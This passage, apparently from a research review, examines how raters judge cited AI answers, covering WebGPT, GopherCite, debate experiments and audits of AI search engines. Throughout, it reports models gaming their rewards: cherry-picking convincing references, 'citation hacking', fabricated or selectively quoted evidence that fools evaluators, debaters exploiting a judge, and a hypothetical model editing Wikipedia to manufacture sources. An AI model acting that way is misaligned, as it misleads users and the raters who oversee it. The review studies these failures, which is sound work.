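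Others have moved towards more detailed rewards. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding search agents only for correct final answers leaves shortcuts and invented facts unpenalized, and adds a reward for each part of the reasoning that cited evidence supports. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces this line of work back to WebGPT and compares model judges that score a citation's relevance and factual support separately. Such judges check citations in every training example, while WebGPT's raters had to do so in one task out of ten, but the judges also make mistakes.

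### Support is easier to judge than truth

Nakano and colleagues had raters judge whether sources supported an answer's claims rather than whether the claims were true, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and someone without expertise may be unable to check them even with a search engine. An unambiguous procedure is also easier to write for judging support, so raters should agree more and produce more usable data per hour. Users benefit too, because they can follow up the same sources.

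The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with reasoning rather than measurements. It gives no agreement figure for raters working without references, so there is nothing to compare the 73% with. The AIS annotators, who judged only support in their second stage, agreed 88% to 92% of the time. That fits the argument, although making a yes-or-no judgment about one text is a different task from choosing between two.

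The researchers warn that their method rewards models that "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if the references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expect this problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

An invented example shows why the seven steps can't catch this. Of twenty equally good studies of a food supplement, five found that it works and fifteen found that it doesn't. A model claims that it works and quotes two of the five. The extracts are real, come from respectable journals and support the claim, so the answer passes every step. Opening the cited pages wouldn't help, because the problem is the fifteen studies the model left out.

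Searching makes such references easy to find. If one web page in ten supports a false claim, a model has a 10% chance of finding support by reading one random page, and a chance of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, by reading 20. WebGPT's best version also generated 64 answers, browsing separately for each, and kept the highest-scoring one. This selection favors convincing references even if the underlying model never learns to look for them.

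The paper considers an extreme case in which a model with access to web forms edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model ever did this by chance, training would reinforce it. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, so it could not make such edits.

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the milder problem, because WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. They tested this with 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, each phrased as a skeptical, a neutral and a believing question. One believing question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often to the believing questions, but the researchers called the evidence only suggestive because they had just 60 questions. They found no clear sign that the answers favored the stance of the question.

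### Do citation rewards lead to selective citing?

Recent experiments show fairly clearly that models cite more when they are rewarded for citing. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward that encouraged legal citations raised the number per answer from 0.056 to 0.609. A program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers to 84 questions, and five of them were *Boxx v. Long*, which looks more like a memorized pattern than research. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses the term "citation hacking" for citing every retrieved document to be sure of covering the right ones, and includes a penalty for irrelevant citations to prevent it.

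*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* examined whether ordinary training has a similar effect. Across twelve open models, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate 47.8 percentage points more in models with post-training (the stage that includes learning from preferences) than in models without it. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations favored the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. The paper's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The experiment did not change the reward during training, and the effect could come from models learning to follow instructions.

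Choosing real sources selectively is different from citing more sources or inventing them. The closest test of selective choice is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training models for approval made evaluators accept more wrong answers. The models sometimes picked fragments of the passage that fitted a wrong answer, which caused trouble even for evaluators who tried to verify the evidence. Both the original and the trained model also made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's made-up evidence more convincing. These observations about evidence come from reading examples rather than counting cases, and the models chose from one passage, not from the web.

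Audits of released systems find many one-sided answers. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to AI search and research tools and called an answer one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Among the tools' research modes, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-5's research mode also had the smallest share of statements unsupported by any listed source, 12.5%, so a tool can support its statements well and still often give one-sided answers. Many of the questions leaned one way, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and the tools may just have answered them as asked.

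*Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's citations in scientific writing with those of human authors. The researchers picked passages so that a third of the human citations supported a point, a third contrasted with it and a third only mentioned earlier work. With or without live web search, only about 10% of the citations GPT-5.1 chose for the same places were contrasting.

A user's opinion can also affect what a model finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models small collections of invented documents and sometimes added a wrong guess to the question and asked the model to check it. When given the wrong guess, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 41 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document that contradicted it, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Some of the effect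 may be mechanical, because a keyword search for the guessed name returns documents that contain it.

None of these audits isolates the cause. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, analyzed 761,495 citations from ten models and found that differences between companies explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. They suspect the companies' search systems more than the models. But models from one company also tend to share training methods, so the citation reward could still be a cause. A direct test would train the same model with and without that reward and compare how balanced its sources are. *DR Tulu* had such a pair of runs, at least for the later part of training, but compared their benchmark scores rather than the balance of their sources.

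### Showing raters both sides

Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence for and against a claim. Two later studies tested whether debate helps people judge claims. Participants gave a first verdict, then either read a debate between two AI models or consulted a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned side, whether or not that side was correct. The single adviser resembles a model that chooses its own references.

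*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and gave the models sources to cite. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and also tried models as judges.

| Topic | Judge | Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
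|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | People | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

In the COVID-19 study, when people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Debate helped in both studies, but people were choosing between two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over a single adviser was also much larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant).

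Debate takes time as well. Rahman and colleagues report that each session took about 11 minutes and covered one claim. At that rate, an answer with five claims would take about 55 minutes, while WebGPT's raters compared two whole answers in 10 minutes. Model judges would save raters' time, but as the table shows, debate helped one and seems to have hurt another, Claude Sonnet 4, though its drop fell just short of statistical significance.

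Developers can also include an opposing model in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also mention a math experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

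A simpler remedy is to tell the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, which Xiao and Yu tried after planting the wrong guess. With this instruction, the Chinese model GLM-5 became 30.1 percentage points more accurate. MiniMax M2.5, also Chinese, opened opposing documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A rater would have been wrong to treat MiniMax's reading of both sides as a sign of a better answer.

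Selection can also be measured directly if the full set of relevant documents is known. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each document from −1 (against a claim) to +1 (for it) and compare the average for the documents an agent read with the average for all available documents. In the supplement example, the two quoted studies average +1 and all twenty average −0.5. In tests with a public research agent, the average after two documents was off by 0.57. The researchers' method predicts a score for every available document, then corrects the result using the documents the agent read and how likely it was to pick each one. This cut the error to 0.23, though the predictions alone cut it to 0.24. A rater couldn't do this with an ordinary cited answer, because it requires a fixed collection of documents and a log of the agent's selection probabilities.

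## DeepMind's GopherCite: giving the rater the quotation

WebGPT's raters could read saved extracts instead of web pages, but they still had to match several extracts to the claims in each answer. DeepMind's GopherCite, presented in March 2022, reduces this work by giving the rater one quotation with each answer, copied word for word from a page. The rater judges whether the quotation supports the answer.

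### How the model produces an exact quotation

GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and puts text from the top results in the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, a page title and a quotation as one string, with fixed symbols separating the three parts.

A language model writes from left to right, so the quotation comes after the answer. For a question $x$ and retrieved documents $D$, the probability of an answer $a$ with a quotation $q$ is

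$$P(a,q \mid x,D) = P(a \mid x,D)\;P(q \mid a,x,D)$$

The second factor shows that the model picks a quotation to fit an answer it has already written. The documents are in the model's context throughout, so the answer may well come from them, but *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* does not guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

Constrained sampling keeps the quotation exact. A language model can normally choose any word fragment in its vocabulary as the next one, but once GopherCite starts a quotation, the software permits only text that matches a retrieved page. Without this constraint, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time after its first round of training. Because of the constraint, raters don't have to look for invented quotations, but an exact quotation can still be irrelevant.

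DeepMind trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons between answers. Like the raters, the model received the quotation but not the rest of the page. Software created 5,817 of the comparisons from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Some of these compared a claim and its real evidence with the same claim and random sentences. Such pairs train the model to score an irrelevant quotation lower than a relevant one, even if human raters sometimes miss the difference.

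### Plausible and supported

Raters compared two answers at a time and could mark each as plausible, supported, both, or neither. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and supported if the quotation is "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true".

An answer can pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why. When asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a date in 1977 but quoted lines that contain no date, so raters marked the answer plausible but not supported.

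GopherCite defines support differently from Google's AIS protocol, whose raters disregard whether a claim is true. GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This rule lets raters reject a false claim that a bad source repeats. It also means two equally careful raters can read the same quotation and reach different verdicts because one knows more about the subject.

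The instructions also came close to the checking rule by requiring raters to prefer an answer that earned both ticks over one that didn't. An empty box counted against the answer, so a rater who skipped the question withheld approval. Raters also had to justify each choice in at least seven words.

### Evidence that raters read the quotations

The raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. DeepMind recruited them through a crowdsourcing site and tested them on 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To qualify, a rater had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility, on support and on overall preference. In the first round, 24 of 100 people passed, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113. These raters supplied all the human training data. The test selects people who share the researchers'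 standards, which partly explains high agreement afterwards.

One set of baselines tests whether raters checked the quotations. The researchers took 115 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers from the Natural Questions dataset, and showed raters the same answers with different quotations from the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Quotation shown with the reference answer | Judged plausible and supported |
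|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence whose wording is closest to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| A passage that a person chose | 83.5% |

The spread in scores across the rows is good evidence that most raters read the quotations, because raters who looked only at the answers would have given about the same score in every row. Neither the AIS study nor WebGPT included such a direct test.

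Each verdict is the majority vote of three raters, however, which hides some individual carelessness. If each rater independently approves a random sentence with probability $p$, the majority approves it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This equals 3.5% when $p$ is about 11%, so individual raters could have approved about one random sentence in nine. Some of those approvals were probably justified, because a few articles were very short.

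### Results, and declining to answer

GopherCite's best version gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of the Natural Questions items, close to the 83.5% for human answers and evidence. It did so for 67% of 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the forum that WebGPT also used. The researchers had kept only forum questions whose top answer included a link, which probably made it easier to find support for answers on the web.

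The study has no overturn rate, because raters saw the quotation from the start. The share of plausible answers that lacked support is a rough substitute, since calling an answer plausible is not the same as approving it. Around 90% of the answers to Natural Questions were plausible and 80% were both plausible and supported, so about one in nine plausible answers lacked support.

Like WebGPT, GopherCite generates many candidate answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If that score is below a threshold, the system can reply "I don't know" instead. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest-scoring answers, over 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and over 80% of its answers to the forum questions were plausible and supported.

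For every 100 Natural Questions items, this means about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones instead of 80 good and 20 bad, so declining loses 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better for forum questions, where declining loses 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones.

Later in 2022, DeepMind applied the same method to conversation in Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google and show the passage it found next to its reply. Raters again judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

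### Why a supported answer can be false

DeepMind tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. Another evaluation presented the answers without quotations, next to lists of known correct and incorrect answers. Only 22.2% were truthful and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for the original Gopher.

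Both evaluations covered the same answers, so at least 37% of all answers (59.3 minus 22.2) were rated plausible and supported but not both truthful and informative. That is more than three in five of the answers rated plausible and supported. Almost all the answers were informative, so most of these failures were false. Ordinary questions would produce far fewer false answers of this kind, because they aren't designed to catch misconceptions.

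When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported by the quotations.

The raters should have rejected these answers under their instructions, since everyone knows that Red Bull does not give people wings. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem. But the standard instructions for comparing answers also told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and the training examples did not cover slogans or fiction. Telling raters to use what they know is evidently a weak safeguard if they aren't told how to apply it.

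The quotation format contributes to the problem. The true answer to the Red Bull question is hard to support because few pages state that people don't grow wings. GopherCite did better on how much of the brain people use, where it could quote an article debunking the 10% myth. Other true statements have no short quotation to support them. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a source would have to list every president's occupations. A rater who insists on a supporting quotation will reject such claims, and training on those verdicts can teach a model to avoid making them.

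### Do quotations save time?

DeepMind expected quotations to make rating faster, but its evaluations compared answer quality rather than rating times. Later experiments timed people doing similar checks.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built a system that selects short spans from its sources and then writes each sentence from them. Crowd workers checked its output and the output of a system that cites whole documents. The short spans cut average checking time from 47 to 22 seconds for summaries and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers to questions.

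For answers, the cited material shrank by a factor of 45, from an average of 2,153 tokens per sentence to 48, but checking time fell by only 41%. At an ordinary reading speed, 2,153 tokens take more than six minutes, so workers who finished in 59 seconds must have skimmed the documents or searched them for the right passage. The spans mainly saved them that search.

The two systems wrote different texts, so this experiment can't show whether people judged more accurately with the spans. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a better test by holding the answers constant and planting errors in some of them. They had 162 people check 15 answers about three popular science articles, with about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the whole article, and another had three paragraphs that a search program matched to the answer. A third group had only a language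 model's explanation of why the answer was right or, for some wrong answers, why it was wrong.

The researchers published accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, and acceptance, the share of answers that people approved. Together these imply how many errors people caught. If $d$ is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} = 0.3d - 0.3(1-d)$$

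because right answers that people accepted count equally in both and cancel out. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

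The paragraphs saved 12.8 seconds per answer, or about three minutes across all 15 answers. The explanations saved about five minutes, but people who relied on them missed most of the errors. This is hard to see in the overall accuracy figures because most of the answers were right, and the differences in those figures are not statistically significant. The number of errors caught matters more than overall accuracy for a rater whose job is to catch unsupported claims.

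Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which people had barely opened the evidence, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The times therefore describe people who complied, and don't show whether shorter evidence makes people more willing to check. The search program also wasn't designed to influence the verdict, whereas GopherCite's quotations come from a model trained to win approval, so its raters might catch fewer errors than the group with paragraphs did.

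Links inside the text can help too. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested SymGen, in which a model writes a reference to a table cell wherever a number should go, and software fills in the value. Readers can hover over the number to see where it came from. Sixty people checked summaries of basketball games, some with a number swapped for a similar one from another cell. The links reduced checking time by an average of 20%, and people were just as likely to find the errors. They were also 5% more confident in their verdicts, although no more accurate.

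In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts an answer relied on reduced the average time to check answers to arithmetic and reading questions from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links between related parts of a document, such as its text and figures. People gave better answers with the links but took about as long as without them, perhaps because they used the time saved on searching to double-check other details.

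*HANSEL* (2026) tested interactive evidence for checking the work of web agents, models that operate a browser. People reached correct verdicts faster and with less effort when they had this evidence. Without it, some repeated the agent's steps in their own browser to verify an answer. The comparison of speed and effort covers only the 88 trials that ended in a correct verdict, and the times from Irons and colleagues also exclude incorrect verdicts. These averages therefore leave out quick, mistaken approvals, the main danger of a faster interface.

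### Quoting in the answer itself

GopherCite puts a quotation next to an answer that may be in the model's own words, so the rater still has to compare the two. An answer that consists of quotations removes most of that work, because the rater only has to check that each quotation keeps its original meaning.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared how long people take to verify quotations and paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote answers consisting mostly of quotations, then rewrote them more and more freely. Thirty-one crowd workers, timed on individual sentences, took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrase than a quotation. They took up to three times as long as for a quotation when GPT-4 had written the sentence without sources and software had matched it to citations afterwards. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers compared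 each worker's times with that worker's own average for quotations. No worker checked citations in more than one version of the answer to the same question.

Unsupported sentences took longer to judge, but they don't explain the result, because the same pattern appeared among sentences that the sources fully supported. Quoted answers saved less time per answer than per sentence, however, because they averaged 57 words, while concise rewrites averaged 33.

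Quoted answers are also less useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four facts about the films and directors without drawing a conclusion. The concise version began with "No" and named the directors and their nationalities. A developer who optimized only for fast checking would get answers like the quoted one.

### What the rater misses without the page

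An exact quotation can still misrepresent its source. Worledge and colleagues found three errors among 1,383 citations in quoted answers, all of them quotations taken out of context. One answer stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental right. The statement may be true, but the quotation doesn't support it, because the words came from a multiple-choice question on a website for students, where they were one of the statements to be judged true or false.

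Three errors in 1,383 is a low rate, but it covers only errors that the crowd workers noticed, and nobody had trained GPT-4 to win their approval. GopherCite's training creates more pressure to quote selectively. The instructions told raters to prefer answers that required less reading, such as those with shorter evidence. Suppose a page says that a drug relieved symptoms, and the next sentence says that the drug was tested in mice. A quotation of only the first sentence is exact, shorter and more convincing. A rater who sees nothing else has no reason to reject it, and the reward model learns to favor it.

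Missing context can also make raters reject sound claims. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that workers had judged unsupported and found that the highlighted spans partly supported about 42% of them. The missing details were often in the same source sentence or an adjacent one. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the group given paragraphs also rejected more correct answers than the group given the whole article, perhaps because people said no when they couldn't find what they needed.

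GopherCite's raters saw each page's title but not its web address, so they often couldn't tell who had published the evidence. One answer said that Swiss watches are sought after because they cover the entire price range. The page title was just "FH", which appears to be the Swiss watch industry's trade federation. The quotation says the watches cover the range, but not that this is why people want them. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported anyway. The address might have made them more suspicious of the source, but they needed only the quotation to notice that the reason was missing.

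A compromise is to show the quotation first and let raters open the page when in doubt. How much time this saves depends on how often they open it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, paragraphs saved 12.8 seconds and checking against the whole article took 45.8, so the saving would disappear if people also did a full check on more than 28% of the answers. They rejected 35% of answers when they had only the paragraphs, so opening the article before every rejection could take longer than starting with it. (The second check would probably be quicker, since they would know what to look for.)

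Raters who open the page only when in doubt will also catch few misleading quotations, because these look convincing. Showing raters a few sentences before and after each quotation by default would take less time than a full check. It would have exposed the multiple-choice question, but it would not reveal a qualification several paragraphs away.

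## Audits of AI search engines: ratings before and after the sources are read

GopherCite's raters saw the quotation from the start, so there is no record of what they would have thought without it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an audit of AI search engines, came closer to recording raters' judgments both before and after they read the sources. Its raters first scored how useful an answer was without seeing its citations, then compared each sentence with the pages cited for it.

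### Three steps for each answer

The audit covered Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four search engines that write answers with citations. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each engine in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches ("what does the x card mean in uno") to essay questions from an entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford ("Should wealth be inheritable?"). NeevaAI returned no answer for about 23% of them, while the other three answered nearly all.

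The 34 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, they read the guidelines and rated five answers, and the researchers gave each of them personal feedback. Raters then did the following for each answer:

1. Read the query and the answer, with the citations removed, and say on five-point scales whether the answer was fluent and whether it was helpful and informative.
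2. Look at the answer again with its citations, and untick any sentence that doesn't need a source, such as a question to the user.
3. Judge whether each cited page gives full, partial or no support to its sentence, and paste in the shortest set of sentences from the page that shows the support.

If a sentence had several citations, raters also judged whether the cited pages together supported all of it. They applied the "according to" test from Google's AIS protocol. Unlike WebGPT's raters, they couldn't let common knowledge go uncited, because the guidelines required a citation even for "The sky is blue".

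The pasted sentences are some evidence that raters complied, since a rater usually has to open a page to copy from it. But a verdict of "no support" required no pasted text, so a hurried rater could give one without reading the page. Such shortcuts would make the engines look worse than they were.

Raters took about four minutes on average to complete all three steps for a cited answer. They earned $1.00 for it, compared with $0.38 for an answer without citations. The researchers set both rates to come to $15 an hour, which allows about 1.5 minutes for an uncited answer. The difference of 2.5 minutes is only a rough estimate of how long checking takes, because it is based on pay rates rather than measured times, and uncited answers may also have been shorter.

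### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues scored the citations in two ways. Citation recall measures how much of the answer has full support:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences fully supported by their citations}}{\text{sentences that need a source}}$$

Citation precision measures how many of the citations do their job:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

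Here $N$ is the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the pages cited for that sentence together support all of it and no single page does. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count toward $T_{ps}$ because the pages support the whole sentence only when taken together.

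One of the paper's examples is an answer with three sentences. The first has two citations that work like the ones in the cycling sentence. The second has one citation, which doesn't support it, and the third has none. One sentence in three has full support, and two citations in three count:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{3} \approx 33\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{0+2}{3} \approx 67\%$$

An engine could raise its recall by citing every page on the web after each sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. If it gave only one citation in a long answer and that citation supported its sentence, its precision would be 100% but its recall would be poor.

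Recall can be low because sentences have no citation or because the cited pages don't support them. Raters can see that a citation is missing without opening anything, but they have to read the cited page to find out whether it supports the sentence. Precision counts only unsupportive citations, so it is a better measure of what raters gain from opening the sources.

Both measures treat a sentence as one unit, even if it contains several claims. Liu and colleagues chose sentences for simplicity, because linguists have no settled definition of a claim.

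### Useful answers with weak support

| Engine | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Raters found the answers very useful, yet only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to (precision measures the share that did). YouChat accounts for much of the low recall because it often gave no citations. Without YouChat, average recall is 65.0% and average precision is 78.1%.

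Some of the faults would be hard to spot without reading the source. One answer said the James Webb Space Telescope captured the first direct image of an exoplanet. According to the NASA page it cited, researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is a different achievement. A reader who had to ask about the telescope's discoveries would probably not notice the error.

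Three raters judged each of 250 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement. Pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a sentence had full support. About half of the sentences did, so raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.64. Pairs agreed on usefulness 86% of the time after the researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points, but most ratings were favorable, so raters would often have agreed by chance.

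### How many approvals would checking have overturned?

The study didn't measure an overturn rate, although the contrast between the two sets of scores suggests a high one. Raters didn't revisit their first scores after reading the sources. Those scores also rated usefulness rather than approval of a cited answer, and raters gave them before seeing any citations. A rater who gave an answer five points might have kept that score even after finding an unsupported sentence.

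The averages do put a floor under the number of answers that were both useful and faulty. An average of 4.50 is half a point below the maximum. An answer that scored 3 or less fell at least two points short, so at most a quarter of the answers can have scored that low, and at least 75% scored 4 or 5. Suppose raters would have approved all of those. If recall is an average over answers, at most 51.5% of answers can have had full support throughout. Even if raters approved every one of these, the rest of the approved answers had at least one unsupported sentence:

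$$\text{implied overturn rate} \ge \frac{75 - 51.5}{75} \approx 31\%$$

Excluding YouChat, whose missing citations a rater could have seen without opening a page, reduces this lower bound to about 11%. The true figure under a strict rule is probably well above that, because one bad sentence fails an answer. A more lenient rule that excused common knowledge would overturn fewer approvals.

The researchers could have made a direct measurement by showing the citations in the first step, asking whether the rater approved the answer, and asking again after the third step. The second question would have taken each rater a few seconds.

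### A correlation that rests on four systems

Liu and colleagues also found that engines with higher citation precision had lower usefulness scores, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weak evidence that raters prefer badly cited answers, because it rests on only the four engine averages in the table, and the usefulness scores differ by just 0.28 points from lowest to highest. Without Bing Chat, the correlation among the remaining three is −0.78. Perplexity.ai scored slightly higher than NeevaAI on both measures, which goes against the pattern.

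The paper also gives averages for twelve kinds of query, and across these, usefulness and precision are instead positively correlated (about +0.74). Essay questions from All Souls had the lowest usefulness (4.38) and the lowest precision (67.8%). Google searches that have both a short answer and a Wikipedia paragraph that answers them scored 4.62 and 81.5%. Easy questions probably produce answers that are both more useful and better supported. Neither correlation shows how an individual rater's opinion of an answer relates to its citations.

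The researchers attribute the negative correlation to some engines copying from their sources. Copied text nearly always has support, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. Bing Chat's sentences overlapped most with the wording of the cited pages, scoring 44.1 on a standard measure of shared phrases, compared with 30.0 for NeevaAI, the next highest. Worledge and colleagues later found a similar tradeoff when GPT-4 answered in quotations.

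### The missing experiment

No known experiment has asked the same people to judge a cited AI answer, open its sources and then judge it again, so we don't know how often checking changes a verdict in each direction. The debate experiments described earlier recorded each person's verdict before and after they read an argument, not the sources.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) offers indirect evidence. In its experiment, people rated how much they trusted a chatbot's answers, some of which had random citations. They trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Their trust in answers whose random citations they had checked was not significantly higher than their trust in answers without citations. This would be expected if checking reveals citations that don't support the answer. But participants chose whether to check, and people who already doubt an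 answer are more likely to look at its sources, so the low trust could have caused the checking, at least in part.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues avoids that problem because the researchers assigned people to different kinds of evidence at random. Nobody judged the same answer twice, but comparing two of the groups gives a rough idea of how many approvals a source might overturn. The published figures imply the following approvals per 100 answers, 30 of them wrong:

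| Evidence shown | Answers approved | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's explanation only | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| Whole article | 71 | 63 | 8 |

If the first group had also read the article and reached the same verdicts as the second, approvals would have fallen by 15, or about 17%. Ten of the lost approvals would have been for wrong answers and five for right ones. These are net changes, so more people could have changed their minds. The explanations also usually argued for the answer, which makes them a more persuasive starting point than a plain answer with a link.

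Checking can also mislead raters, as the five lost approvals of right answers show. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found across five experiments that people who search online to judge misinformation can end up believing it more. Their participants searched freely, while raters under the checking rule read a named page. But a false answer may cite a page that repeats the same falsehood, and a rater who initially doubted the answer might then approve it. The overturn rate does not count such changes.

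### Later audits

Later audits also lack verdicts from before and after raters read the sources, but they help to estimate how many approved answers are faulty if raters approve faulty answers about as readily as sound ones. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users remained satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

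Three audits cover different subjects. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automatic test of medical answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, audited news answers with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In 2026, at the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi examined AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results.

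| Audit | Judge | What the judge compared | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | GPT-4, tested against physicians | Each statement with all the sources in the answer | 30% of statements and nearly half of answers, for GPT-4 with web search |
| EBU | 271 journalists | An answer's claims with the sources it gave | 31% of answers had significant problems, 56% had at least some |
| Oumi | Oumi's own model | Each claim with the cited passages | 33% of claims and 56% of correct answers |

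The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in strictness. SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, while Liu and colleagues required each sentence to be supported by the pages cited for it. The journalists judged how serious the problems were, so an answer with a minor unsupported detail could avoid the worst rating.

#### Medical answers

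The SourceCheckup researchers had physicians review hundreds of statements with their sources, then tested GPT-4 on the same task. GPT-4's judgments matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. The researchers then used GPT-4 to judge over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, taken from five models' answers to 1,200 questions.

Just over half of the answers from GPT-4 with web search were fully supported. If 30% of statements lacked support and the faults fell at random, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, so the faults must have clustered in some answers. The share of faulty answers therefore can't be calculated from the share of faulty statements alone. Answers to questions based on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice did worst, with only 30% fully supported.

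In one answer, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way through the patient. The source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and use less energy. A rater who checked only that the page was about defibrillators would have missed that it didn't support the recommended dose. A page that supports the claim may still be out of date or concern the wrong patients. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats these problems as separate from support, and the checking rule doesn't cover them.

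#### News answers

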